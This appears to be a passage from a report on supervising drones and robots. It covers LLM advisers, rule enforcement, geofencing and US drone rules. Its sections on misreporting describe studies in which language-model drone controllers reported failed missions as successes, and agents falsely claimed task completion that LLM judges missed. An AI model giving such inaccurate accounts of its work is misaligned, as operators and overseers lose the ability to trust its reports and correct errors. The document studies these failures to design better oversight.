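For the building test, the advice gives the drone's altitude as 350, with no unit. If that means feet, the drone is below Part 107's general limit of 400 feet. A drone within 400 feet of a building may fly higher, up to 400 feet above the building's top, which would be 780 feet here. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *If I operate my drone within 400 Ft. radius* that this allowance does not remove the need for authorisation in airspace such as Class D. The legal problem is therefore more likely to be the drone's expiring authorisation than the height of the building.

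The Regulatory Auditor did flag the authorisation, and its advice is probably the most useful in the three tests because it gives a deadline and two ways to meet it. But it prints the deadline as `20:00:00Z`. The Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time, so in South Bend in June the authorisation would end at 4 p.m. An operator who took it for 8 p.m. could fly illegally for four hours. The message "Authorisation ends at 4 p.m., in 25 minutes" would prevent the mistake.

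None of the printed advice cites the rule or standard behind it. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang gave the model references to standards to make its advice more reliable, but the operator cannot quickly check whether an instruction comes from one of those standards.

### Cameras off, or keep recording?

In one scenario, the Ethical Governor recommended disabling the cameras to protect privacy, while the Regulatory Auditor advised continued recording for compliance and traceability. The paper does not identify the scenario, and its printed responses do not include the advice to keep recording. In the scenario beside the prison, the Regulatory Auditor instead warned against capturing restricted footage. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang see the disagreement as a strength because it reveals legitimate competing concerns.

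That defence works only if both concerns are legitimate, and the rules give weak support to either recommendation. The GDPR, whose full title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), limits personal data to "what is necessary" for its purpose. A search for a missing person needs pictures, so this principle does not require anyone to switch the cameras off. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* lists protecting vital interests and carrying out public-interest tasks among the lawful grounds for using personal data, and a rescue could plausibly rely on either. Footage of prisoners in a yard would be much harder to justify. (EU law would not normally apply to a search in Indiana anyway, though designers can adopt its principles as an ethical standard.)

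The case for recording is weaker still. Part 107's operating rules don't require video recording. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang cite DO-200B for logging and traceability, but FAA's *Acceptance of Aeronautical Data Processes and Associated Databases* (2016) explains that DO-200B covers the quality of aeronautical databases, such as those for terrain and navigation. Traceability there is a quality of the data and is unrelated to filming a flight. The Regulatory Auditor has other sources too, and a police force might have its own recording policy. If so, the advice should name that policy.

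Article 5 of the GDPR, the Ethical Governor's own source, provides a better reason to keep some record, because it also requires the organisation in charge to be able to show that it complied. A log of the drone's position, camera direction and commands would help the organisation do so without storing pictures of prisoners.

The operator therefore doesn't have to choose between the two recommendations. They can keep the live video on so that the search continues, point the camera away from the prison, and address the storage problem by saving only the frames that may show a survivor.

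This solution is easy to find with time to think. Suppose the drone is 80 metres from the prison and flying towards it at 5 metres per second, so the operator has 16 seconds before it arrives. If they spend five seconds reading two opposite instructions, they have 11 left to work out which instruction is law, which is good practice and whether a compromise exists. Many operators would guess or do nothing. Doing nothing would also decide the outcome, because the camera would stay in its current mode.

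Hiding a real conflict would be worse, since the operator may know something that resolves it, such as an agreement with the prison. But the message should include what will happen by default and when: "Prison in view in 16 seconds. Live video stays on. Recording will pause unless you cancel."

Running the advisers on the planned route before take-off would help. The prison is on the map, so RAVEN could flag the conflict while the incident commander still has time to phone. The 16 seconds would then be only for conflicts that nobody could have found earlier.

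RAVEN's last step might also hide the conflict. A model that has to fit everything into two sentences could drop one of the recommendations or merge them into something like "manage cameras in line with privacy and compliance needs". The operator would then not know there was a choice to make.

### Pushing advice or waiting for a question

RAVEN pushes its advice to the operator in a format similar to a warning message. Hernandez and Cleland-Huang plan to compare this with a pull design, in which operators ask for advice, and with mixtures of the two.

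A pull design avoids interruptions, but operators can ask only about limits they suspect. Someone who has not noticed the prison will not ask about filming it. Asking works better for questions the operator already has, such as whether a landing on the lawn would have to be reported. (Under Part 107, the pilot must report damage to someone else's property within ten days if both the repair cost and the property's value exceed $500.)

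Pushed advice competes with the drones' own alerts for space on the screen and for the operator's attention. It can also become repetitive. If RAVEN responds whenever the wind rises past 20 mph, and this happens once a minute, the operator will get ten nearly identical warnings in ten minutes. The software could instead wait until the wind had risen another 3 mph before repeating the warning.

An adviser should probably show a single line unprompted when a limit is about to apply and carrying on would breach it, and give the explanation only when the operator asks. A user study should count both the limits that operators notice and the sightings they miss while reading advice, because an adviser that protects the prisoners' privacy but distracts the operator from a swimmer makes the rescue worse.

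### Missed constraints and invented rules

A constraint can get lost at any of RAVEN's four steps. The software may not treat a change as an event, the model may select the wrong advisers, the chosen adviser may omit the constraint, or the summary may leave it out. If each step preserves a constraint 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 81 percent of constraints will reach the operator.

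The event step is particularly weak for gradual changes. A steadily draining battery changes little from one second to the next, and so does the time left before a deadline. RAVEN's reminder about the expiring authorisation came in a scenario with wind shear. In calm air, a timer would have to start the process.

Engineers could remove the selection step and always consult all three advisers, allowing each to return nothing. This would eliminate one source of omissions and save a request to the model. It would also produce more irrelevant advice, so the summary step would have to filter it out more reliably.

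When RAVEN is silent, the operator also cannot tell whether no constraint applies or the airspace data has failed to load. The screen should show when the advisers last ran and which data they lacked. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a way to test whether a model reports such gaps. It gives a model the record of a tool that has already failed, then scores whether the reply is honest about what the model did and did not observe. The benchmark checks for false claims of success and for details the model had no evidence for. A version for RAVEN could disconnect the airspace map and check whether the Regulatory Auditor reports missing data or reports that there are no restrictions.

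Invented rules may be harder to catch than missing ones, because an instruction from something called a Regulatory Auditor sounds official. For the prototype, Hernandez and Cleland-Huang selected the reference material by hand. They plan to add retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. That should reduce the number of invented rules, but it would not help if engineers chose the wrong standard, as arguably happened with DO-200B.

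Each piece of advice should therefore cite a specific clause, and ordinary code should check that the clause exists and display it on request. The code could not determine whether the clause supports the advice, but an engineer reviewing the prison test would quickly see that a standard for aeronautical databases does not support it.

### When the report is wrong

Language models can also misreport facts about the drone itself. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) measured this in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, using models that commanded drones through a server. The models received tasks in plain English, such as flying a square and landing, and chose each command themselves. The researchers scored 1,037 trials, nearly all in simulation, using flight data rather than the models' accounts.

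The models failed 123 trials and reported 62 of them to the operator as successes. These false reports occurred in 6 percent of all trials. In one case, a model reported that the mission was complete while giving the drone's position as 1,209 metres from its launch point.

In 30 of the 62 cases, the researchers' own server wrote the false success message and the model repeated it. For example, the server sometimes reported a mission as complete when the drone had not flown all of it. In the largest group of failures, 20 trials, the model sent the next command without checking that the drone had arrived. The tool had returned "success", which meant only that the drone had accepted the command. The models reported all 20 trials as successes. By contrast, they made no false claims in the 18 trials from the six failure categories where the error was obvious.

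These rates do not apply to RAVEN, because its model advises and does not fly anything. However, errors can arise in the same way, because RAVEN also turns other software's data into sentences. If the world state wrongly lists a landing site as clear, all three advisers could repeat the mistake. An operator might then mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, when all three come from one model reading the same data.

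Misleading labels can also cause errors. In Ramos Silva and Burke's flights of real drones, some models reported holding position for about 10 seconds when the drone had held for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. They had relied on a command whose description suggested a pause, although it took effect instantly. RAVEN may have made the same kind of error when it treated the lawn as a restricted area.

Sometimes the instruments are wrong. On one of the real drones, nearby electronics had warmed the pressure sensor that measures altitude. When the propellers cooled the sensor at take-off, its readings falsely indicated a climb, so the autopilot flew the drone downwards while every altitude display stayed steady. An adviser with access only to those displays would have had no reason to issue a warning.

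A second language model may not be a reliable check on the first. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied software agents that claim to have finished a task when they have not. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, these false claims made up 75.8 percent of failures among designs that explicitly signal completion. Language models acting as judges on these tasks scored at best 0.54 at identifying the false claims, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, apparently because they took long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success. In another set of tasks, confident closing messages misled the judges.

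Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the component that holds the facts about a mission should report the mission's status. For RAVEN, ordinary code would fill in the battery level, distances and deadlines directly from the sensors and permits, and the language model would only explain why they matter. Code should also run any countdown. In 110 simulated flights where the prompt specified a hold of about ten seconds, only 26 came within two seconds of it, because the models had no clock.

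### Advice that arrives too late

RAVEN needs at least three rounds of requests to the language model: one to select the advisers, one to get their advice if they all run at once, and one to write the summary. Ramos Silva and Burke's measurements give a rough idea of how long this would take. For the 11 models they reached directly over the internet, the median decision time per turn ranged from 0.65 to 3.05 seconds, so three rounds would take about 2 to 9 seconds. Small models on a laptop took 14.5 to 35.3 seconds per turn, or about 44 to 106 seconds for three. RAVEN might be faster, because each of Ramos Silva and Burke's prompts also included a long list of drone commands.

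Some models are slower still. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models as controllers for a simulated robot. The most successful model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed every task but took 30 to 150 seconds per request, which the paper describes as impractical for a robot that has to react quickly.

With the drone 16 seconds away, advice from an internet model would arrive 7 to 14 seconds before the drone reached the prison, while advice from the laptop would arrive too late. This is a practical problem for rescuers because a flood or hurricane can take down the mobile network, leaving only the laptop.

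Even the faster advice may be out of date when it arrives. If the Regulatory Auditor's text gives the distance to the prison as 80 metres and takes nine seconds to arrive, the drone is by then 35 metres away. A simple rule in ordinary code could display "Prison 80 m ahead" immediately and keep the distance current. The adviser's explanation could follow for an operator who has time to read it.

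## Whether a constraint should advise the operator or bind the machine

An operator can read RAVEN's advice about the prison and film the yard anyway. The drone's software could instead turn the camera away or stop the drone from flying closer. Designers can treat a constraint in three ways.

| Treatment | What the drone does at the prison boundary | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Shows the limit on the screen and flies on | The operator |
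| Overridable block | Stops until the operator confirms that it should continue | The operator, after a deliberate extra step |
| Absolute block | Stops, whatever the operator orders | The people who wrote the rule |

Warnings suit constraints that depend on judgment or on facts the software lacks. A drone cannot detect whether a homeowner has agreed to let rescuers film the garden, but the operator may have just spoken to the owner. But a busy operator may miss a warning or dismiss it out of habit.

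An overridable block suits a limit that is nearly always right but has legitimate exceptions, such as a ban on entering restricted airspace that a controller can open to a rescue flight. If the operator forgets about the restriction, the drone stops at the boundary instead of entering illegally.

An absolute block suits a limit when a breach would do severe harm, the machine can reliably detect the breach, and nobody can think of a good reason to allow it. The minimum distance between two search drones is a good candidate, because the drones share their positions and would never have to collide to carry out a rescue.

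The time an override takes matters as much as whether one exists. If the operator has to wait an hour for someone else to lift a block, the override will come too late to save a drowning person, and the block is in effect absolute. A block that the operator lifts with one tap twenty times a day has become a warning.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a machine that enforces ethical limits on itself owes much to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2007 he proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that chooses an action and the weapon, and checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and the robot's orders. The robot may fire only if

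some rule obliges it to attack, and no rule forbids it

The governor never chooses a target, so engineers can add it to planning software that they don't fully trust. If the governor lacks the information to justify an attack, the robot does not fire. Arkin's design also lets a human overrule the governor, but that person must explicitly accept responsibility.

Arkin hoped that robots would follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot does not shoot out of fear or anger. But a rule against firing on civilians protects them only if the robot can recognise a civilian. Some rules also require a judgment that software probably cannot make, such as whether the expected harm to bystanders is out of proportion to the military gain.

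RAVEN's Ethical Governor shares its name with Arkin's but only gives advice. Arkin's default of doing nothing is usually harmless for a weapon, but a rescue drone that does nothing may leave someone to drown. Machines that help people therefore need rules that require them to act as well as rules that stop them.

### A rule with its exceptions

In 2022, Bev Townsend and colleagues proposed a format for such rules, which they called SLEEC rules after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they cover. Each rule has a default response followed by a list of exceptions.

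De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. In plain English, their rule for pauses during training is:

1. If the patient is not exercising, wait one minute and show the next exercise.
2. Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case offer encouragement.
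3. Unless the robot has already done so, in which case ask on the screen how the patient wants to continue.
4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session, tell the patient and call a nurse.

The exceptions reflect different values. Encouragement is meant to improve the patient's health. The question on the screen puts the patient's choice ahead of finishing the exercises, and the last exception puts avoiding harm ahead of both.

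The software checks the listed exceptions in order and stops at the first one that does not apply, so a later exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also apply.

| Patient who has paused | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Finished the repetitions and feels well | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
| Stopped early | Encourages the patient |
| Stopped early again after encouragement, and is in pain | Suspends the session and calls a nurse |
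| Stopped early because of pain, with no encouragement yet | Encourages the patient |
| Finished the repetitions but is in pain | Shows the next exercise after a minute |

The last two rows are alarming. De Sanctis and colleagues say they put the physical check last so that the robot can distinguish low motivation from a real problem, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. That explains why the robot encourages a patient who stops early, but not why it moves on to the next exercise with a patient who finished in pain.

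The mealtime rule has a similar flaw. Its alert for dangerously low blood sugar comes after exceptions for patients who are asleep and in the dreaming stage of sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk would only get a reminder to eat. A separate rule for each danger, with no earlier conditions, would fix both cases.

### Enforcing the rules during operation

In the study of norms, an obligation is something one must do and a permission is something one may do. Arkin's governor decides whether the robot has permission to fire. The care robot's rules contain only obligations, and even a ban is written as one. If someone without authorisation asks for medical data, the robot must withhold the data and explain why.

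A person gives permission only when the robot requests it. Suppose a patient who values privacy is about to train in a room at 26 degrees or more. The robot asks whether it may leave the door open. If the patient agrees, the session starts; otherwise, the robot closes the door and alerts a nurse.

The enforcement software runs the MAPE-K cycle beside the robot's normal program. It monitors the conditions named in the rules, works out which obligations apply and sends them to the robot's task manager, which puts them ahead of its existing plans. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the possible situations into three regions:

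- In an ethics-respectful state, no rule requires a response.
- In an ethics-critical state, a rule requires a response, and making that response returns the robot to an ethics-respectful state.
- In an ethics-disregarding state, the robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back. This can happen because it has no rules, because its rules leave something out, or because it fails to do what they require.

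The robot enters an ethics-critical state even when a patient is only resting between exercises and nothing is wrong. A gap in the rules is more worrying, because the software would detect no obligation and treat the situation as respectful.

Before the robot can change its behaviour, it also has to reach a quiescent state, a stable condition in which a change is safe. If a drone is lowering a float on a line when a rule requires it to leave the area, it should release the float or pull it up before flying off. It remains in breach of the rule in the meantime, so designers have to count that time as part of the machine's response.

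De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it selected the expected obligations every time. The robot received an obligation an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would travel about 40 centimetres during the average delay. The time needed to reach a quiescent state would add to the delay.

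The perfect score shows that the software applied the rules as written, but not that the rules are good, because the expected answers came from the same logic. If a patient had finished the repetitions in pain, the test would have counted showing the next exercise as a success. To check the rules, the team interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC rules. Nurses and patients would probably have spotted different problems.

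Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so large rule sets slow the software down. This hardly matters for the care robot, whose nine rules have about 23 clauses. The team also demonstrated the training rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype could not yet handle timed obligations such as the one-minute wait.

The patient has no general power to override an obligation. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that a later version could let the robot and the user negotiate. Staff can already replace the rules while the robot is running, which helps with the next patient but is too slow for someone who objects during a session.

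### Checking a language model's search plans

Fixed rules work poorly for a decision such as where to search next, because a plan can respect every flight limit and still send the drone to the wrong wood. The Notre Dame group addressed this problem in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025). They define a cognition envelope as separate software that checks a language model's decision against outside evidence before the drone may act on it.

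In their example, a drone looking for an elderly man with glasses photographs a broken pair on a rock. A language model describes the picture, rates its relevance as high, proposes nearby areas to search and decides who should handle the task. The envelope then compares the proposed areas with a probability map. For each small square of ground, the map multiplies two numbers:

probability ∝ how easily the person could have reached it × how strongly its features attract lost people

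The first number depends on walking speed, terrain and the time since the last sighting. The second is higher near features such as trails, roads and shorelines. The envelope adds up the values of the squares in each search area, adjusts for the area's size, then ranks the proposed area and compares its score with the best one.

Suppose, using invented thresholds, that the envelope accepts an area if it ranks above 80 percent of the others and scores at least half as much as the best. If an area fails this test but ranks above 50 percent of the others or scores at least a fifth as much as the best, the envelope alerts the operator. It rejects the rest. It would alert the operator about a wood that ranks above 90 percent of the others but has only 30 percent of the best score, and it would reject a lake that ranks above 40 percent and has 10 percent of the best score. A second check limits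 the flying time and battery power that a plan may use.

The thresholds become looser when no area on the map is clearly the most likely. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues explain that the operator can then review more borderline plans. But the thresholds for automatic acceptance also become looser, so some plans are accepted without review just when the map is least informative. This may be reasonable for a search, since a drone loses little by exploring when every area looks equally likely, but it would be a bad rule for dropping a float.

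The team wrote ten search scenarios, half based on real incidents, and varied the clues and elapsed time to produce roughly 350 tests.

| Location of the clue | Plans approved | Sent to the operator | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, given the last sighting | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Remote, and probably out of reach | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope was stricter about remote clues. The paper includes no independent judgment of which plans deserved approval, so the figures do not give an error rate. If the operator has to review 43 percent of the plans that follow from plausible clues, the workload could also be heavy in a search with many clues.

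These results come from a map that ignored the new clue. When the team updated the map to include it, the envelope allowed more plans. The update makes sense, because a man's glasses are good evidence that he passed by. But the map changes only if the language model has rated the clue at least moderately relevant. If the model mistakes a stranger's glasses for the missing man's, the map will shift towards them and the envelope will be more likely to allow the model's mistaken plan, so the check is no longer independent of the model. The model made no such mistake with the ten irrelevant clues it was given, but ten is a small sample.

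The envelope itself can also be wrong. If its terrain data omits a footbridge, it may reject a search of the far bank, where the man is sitting. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues call this problem "verifying the verifier" and recommend testing the envelope on unusual cases and auditing what it approves and rejects.

It is unclear whether a rejection is final. The formal definition distinguishes it from an alert, but elsewhere the paper describes the envelope as sending plans it does not approve to a person. In the case of the man by the footbridge, this determines whether the operator could override the block. When the language model refers a clue to the operator, the drone continues its current task in the meantime. This is a sensible fallback for search plans in general, since the drone is still doing something useful.

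### Why DJI replaced blocks with warnings

DJI, the Chinese company that leads the market for small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013, using software to keep its drones out of places such as airports and prisons. Regulators were worried about close calls with aircraft, and the lawyer Kevin Pomfret told Fortune (2015) that the industry was recognising their calls for action.

The system was stricter in some zones than in others. DroneDeploy's *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas* explains that only DJI could unlock a restricted zone, by manual approval, but pilots could authorise themselves in some less sensitive zones. On 13 January 2025, restricted zones in the United States became "Enhanced Warning Zones" (DJI, 2025). The app now alerts the pilot but no longer stops the drone. The pilot still needs the FAA's authorisation where the law requires it.

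DJI gave several reasons for no longer blocking flights over airports. Aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and none had made geofencing compulsory in the decade since DJI introduced it. Hunterbrook Media's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that the FAA says it does not require manufacturers to include geofencing. DJI's old maps also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's zones, which sometimes confused pilots about where they could fly.

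The company's best argument is delay. A pilot could get the FAA's automated approval immediately and then have to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone. In an interview reported by TechSpot, Wayne Baker, who works with emergency services for DJI, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when rescuers had no time to deal with permissions. DJI's policy head, Adam Welsh, added that staff were on duty around the clock and aimed to answer unlock requests within an hour, but that the workload had been "growing exponentially".

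An hour is far too long to wait in a river search, but this is an argument against slow overrides, and DJI could have let certified pilots lift a block themselves in seconds. Emergency services could also prepare by requesting unlocks in advance. CoFireTech's *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, guidance from the state of Colorado, includes a template letter that requests an unlock for all of an agency's DJI drones. DJI's claim that geofencing was always meant for education rather than enforcement is unconvincing, because the software prevented take-off.

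Critics thought DJI was giving up a useful protection. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* cites Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, who pointed to evidence that geofencing had helped aviation safety. An employee of a drone-detection vendor argued in Commercial UAV News that a blocked take-off gave police time to find the pilot. Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast, helps trace a pilot but does not keep the drone on the ground.

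The timing also caused suspicion. Moore notes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the change came ten days after the US government took a step towards banning DJI's drones, and five days after one of them hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. DJI denied any political motive. Moore adds that geofencing may not have mattered in the collision, because the aircraft seems to have stayed outside the restricted airspace.

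### What happened after the change

ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), an FAA-sponsored study that ended just before the change, describes a drone that took off from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and flew over a federal prison and then the county jail. Geofencing did not keep that drone out, whoever made it. Near the airport in Daytona Beach, 161 of 335 flights went above the altitude limit for automatic approval, though some may have had other permission.

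The study also shows why exceptions matter. While a temporary flight ban for a VIP's visit was in force in Indianapolis, the receivers detected two drones close to the protected site. ASSURE's researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, because it was well placed to watch the site. The other worried them more because it had a poor view of the site. An absolute block would have grounded both drones, including the suspected police drone.

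ASSURE predicted that removing the blocks would probably increase incursions, but its data could not test this. Violations were already rising, so later increases may not be due to the removal. Commercial UAV News reports that the detection company Dedrone counted more than 12,600 drones in banned airspace around US events in 2024, 8 percent more than in 2023. ASIS's *Drone Reports Near U.S. Airports Reflect Rising Issue for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a JetBlue pilot's report of hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into New York. An inspection found no damage. Neither the rise in violations nor the reported collision shows what geofencing would have prevented.

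DJI says Europe had "no evidence of increased risk" after a similar change, which is weaker than evidence that the risk stayed the same. Europe would be a good place to test this, because DJI made the change there in stages. Belgium, Germany and France switched in January 2024; Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg in June; and the remaining EU countries in January 2025. Researchers could compare incursions in countries that had switched with those in countries that had not, and compare DJI's drones with other makes.

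In November 2025, DJI began extending the change to its remaining markets and announced it would retire its unlocking service in early 2026. The United States now relies more on punishment. The FAA can fine a drone operator up to $75,000 per violation, and since 2026 its policy has required legal action when a drone violates airspace restrictions. Fines may deter a pilot who knows the rules and is tempted to break them. They do much less to stop a pilot who overlooks the warning, which is the case a block handles best.

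### Limits on the operator's own commands

Software can also block a person's order. In the July 2026 model from Nelson and colleagues, the drone shortens or refuses an unsafe movement. They argue that operators give bad commands because they cannot see well, are distracted or have lost track of where the drone is. An operator 200 metres away may order the drone to move right without noticing the slope beside it.

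The limits are tight, and a command to climb or descend moves the drone at most half a metre. But the anchor point that the drone must stay near moves with each new command, so an operator can still take the drone a long way in small steps. The software keeps checking the limits during each movement. If the drone is about to breach a hard limit, it stops and hovers, then returns to its anchor if it can do so safely.

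These limits work well for a careful inspection but could be dangerous in an emergency. Suppose a rescue helicopter appears over the trees and the operator orders the drone down. Descending the necessary 10 metres would take 20 commands. If confidence in the terrain map has fallen below the threshold, the drone will not descend at all and will keep hovering in the helicopter's path. The 737 MAX crashes showed that it can be fatal when software overrides a correct human command.

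The model treats two reasons for refusing a movement in much the same way: the software has found an obstacle in the drone's path, or its data is too old or uncertain to tell whether there is one. An obstacle is a good reason to block the movement. If the data is inadequate, it would be better to ask the operator, who may be able to see that the way is clear. The message could be "Terrain uncertain. Descend anyway?", with the check for nearby drones still active.

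Nelson and colleagues describe no such override. A pilot could switch to a handheld controller, but that could remove several protections when the pilot wants to bypass only one. The software should always accept the "stop" command, which the prototype supports, even if it refuses others.

### How often the block is right

A block prevents harm when the operator would have ignored a correct warning. It causes harm when the operator would have rightly ignored a warning, either because the software is wrong or because the situation is a legitimate exception. The table shows the outcomes of 100 warnings or blocks if operators ignore one in five correct warnings and obey half of the mistaken ones.

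| | Software right 90 times | Software right 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| Warning: harmful actions that go ahead | 18 | 12 |
| Warning: good actions that the operator abandons | 5 | 20 |
| Warning: total mistakes | 23 | 32 |
| Absolute block: good actions prevented | 10 | 40 |

If allowing a harmful action is as serious as blocking a good one, the block is better when the software is right 90 percent of the time, and the warning is better when it is right 60 percent of the time. If allowing a harmful action is ten times as serious, the block is better in both cases. Designers therefore have to estimate the software's accuracy in the field, the operators' behaviour and the harm from each kind of mistake. A rule that is accurate enough to block actions in clear weather may be less accurate in fog, where it should only warn the operator.

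A block that the operator can override can combine the advantages of advising and binding, but only if the operator has information that the software lacks. Otherwise the override just adds another chance to make a mistake. In the Austin school-bus case, a remote worker gave one wrong answer, and the car then drove past the bus. For a constraint that serious, designers could require confirmation from a second person or an independent sensor before the block lifts.

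US flight rules make an exception for in-flight emergencies, and software that always enforces the rules takes that exception away. Designers could keep it by adding a clearly marked emergency override that works immediately and records each use.

### When absolute blocks conflict

Absolute constraints may each be reasonable, but together they can leave the machine with no permitted action. Suppose separate rules forbid a drone to fly over a prison, land on water, or land near people. If its battery runs low between the prison and a crowded riverbank, every option breaks a rule. The drone will still come down, and where it lands may depend on the order in which the software happens to check the rules.

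De Sanctis and colleagues look for conflicts before the robot starts work. Developers declare pairs of actions that cannot go together, such as opening and closing the same door, and simulations show whether the rules ever require both. This helps with conflicts that someone has thought of. For a drone, planners could also check in advance that at least one permitted landing place is always within reach along the route. If not, they should change the route or decide which rule to override. This is easier when the system has fewer absolute blocks.

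### Who is responsible after an override

It is fair to hold the operator who overrode the block responsible if they understood the limit, had time to think and could have left the block in place. It is less fair if the screen showed an empty landing site because the video had frozen. The people who built the display would then share the responsibility, and so would a manager who had told operators to override such blocks routinely.

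An overridable block also makes the operator answerable for leaving it in place. If the drone stops at the boundary while a child drowns beyond it, people will ask why the operator did not override the block. If the block is absolute, they will ask those who wrote the rule why it allowed no override. An organisation that imposes an absolute block should therefore name the person who approved it and will answer for cases where the block was wrong.

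Investigators need a record to resolve this. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend logging each decision's inputs, checks, confidence and outcome. For an override, the log should also include what the operator's screen showed, how long the operator had to decide, and a reason, which the operator can add after the emergency.

If every override leads to a disciplinary inquiry, operators will avoid overriding even when they should. A fire service could instead review overrides for patterns after each mission. If operators have lifted the same block 30 times for the same good reason, the rule probably needs another "unless" clause.

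## What regulators require of supervision

The law already settles some design decisions about overrides. Rules for drones, robotaxis, weapons and ships differ on who must be able to intervene, what that person must know, how many machines one person may supervise, and how quickly the person must act. Most name a responsible person, but few set a time limit for intervening. Without a limit, a company can comply even if that person always intervenes too late.

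### Part 107: one pilot for each drone

Part 107, the US rules for small civil drones, makes a "remote pilot in command" directly responsible for each flight and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must hold an FAA certificate and have "the ability to direct" the drone so that it complies with the rules.

Somebody must also watch the drone throughout the flight. Glasses and contact lenses are allowed, but watching through binoculars or on video does not meet the requirement. The watcher must know where the drone is and which way it is heading, look out for other aircraft, and judge whether the drone endangers anyone. A visual observer may do this job, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone.

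The requirement gives the pilot evidence that does not depend on the drone's own instruments. When the pressure sensor on Ramos Silva and Burke's drone warmed, the altitude displays stayed steady while the drone sank, but anyone watching it could have seen it descend.

The FAA allows a pilot to fly only one drone at a time. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the agency's 2016 explanation that real-time crew duties are "a concentration-intensive activity". The FAA can waive the limit, and public agencies can get separate permissions. Without either, it would be illegal for one operator to search a river with five drones.

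Part 107 sets no time limit in seconds for a pilot to intervene. Its closest requirement is that someone without a certificate may fly only if the pilot in command supervises directly and can "immediately take direct control". The text has no such rule for software, so a pilot supervising an autopilot needs only a general ability to direct it. This difference made sense when most small drones did little by themselves, but it is harder to defend for a drone that chooses its own search pattern.

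The rule also cannot ensure that anyone pays attention. The Uber operator in Tempe was supervising only one vehicle and had a full view of the road and a brake pedal, but she was looking at her phone.

### Part 108: a coordinator and a supervisor

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a different arrangement, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight (FAA, 2025). The proposal drew more than a million comments. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline for the final rule as 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has been examining the rule since 10 July. The final rule may differ from the proposal described below.

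Badgi (*Beyond Line of Sight*, 2026) expects that routine flights of this kind could transform emergency response. The proposal would change nearly everything in Part 107 for the person supervising them.

| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has final authority | Remote pilot in command | Operations supervisor |
| Who intervenes during the flight | Remote pilot in command | Flight coordinator |
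| Qualification | FAA certificate | No pilot certificate; coordinators need five supervised hours on the same make and model |
| How the person follows the drone | By eye | Through the drone's own systems |
| Drones per person | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | As many as the coordinator can manage safely |

The first two rows matter most. Part 107 gives final authority to the person who can steer the aircraft, whereas Part 108 would separate that authority from the ability to steer. According to Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, the operations supervisor would have final authority over all the operator's aircraft but would not deal with them directly. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* assigns the flight coordinator to oversee the flights and intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary".

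A coordinator who sees a drone sinking towards the river could therefore act without asking. It is less clear who would decide whether the drone should back off from the frightened swimmer, since that might save him or lose him. The supervisor may be dealing with another mission, so a fire service would need to settle before take-off whether the coordinator may make that choice alone.

Some in the industry doubt that coordinators would have much power even over safety. DLA Piper (2025) reports their objection that coordinators could give only high-level commands through automated systems, which would effectively rule out direct pilot control. There is a good argument for this limit, since a coordinator with no throttle could not repeat the mistake that helped send the Notre Dame drone to 734 feet. But a high-level command has to pass through the software that the coordinator is trying to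 correct. If the autopilot has wrongly determined from reflections that it must land, it might not carry out a command to climb.

In the proposal's preamble, which DroneXL (2025) quotes, the FAA reasons that the pilot's role is already shrinking and that the industry relies on technology to keep flights safe, partly because nobody on board could do so. This is a good reason to demand reliable automation, but not to weaken the coordinator's controls, because the coordinator is the only person left who can correct a mistake.

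The coordinator would also depend on the machine for information about other aircraft. Drones would detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. As Pilot Institute describes the proposal, they would have to detect other aircraft only over the most crowded areas. Elsewhere, a low-flying aeroplane that broadcasts nothing would have to give way to the drone, except near airports and in some controlled airspace. Unlike a Part 107 pilot, who might see that aeroplane, a coordinator 50 miles away would have no way to know it was there.

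### How many drones, and how much training

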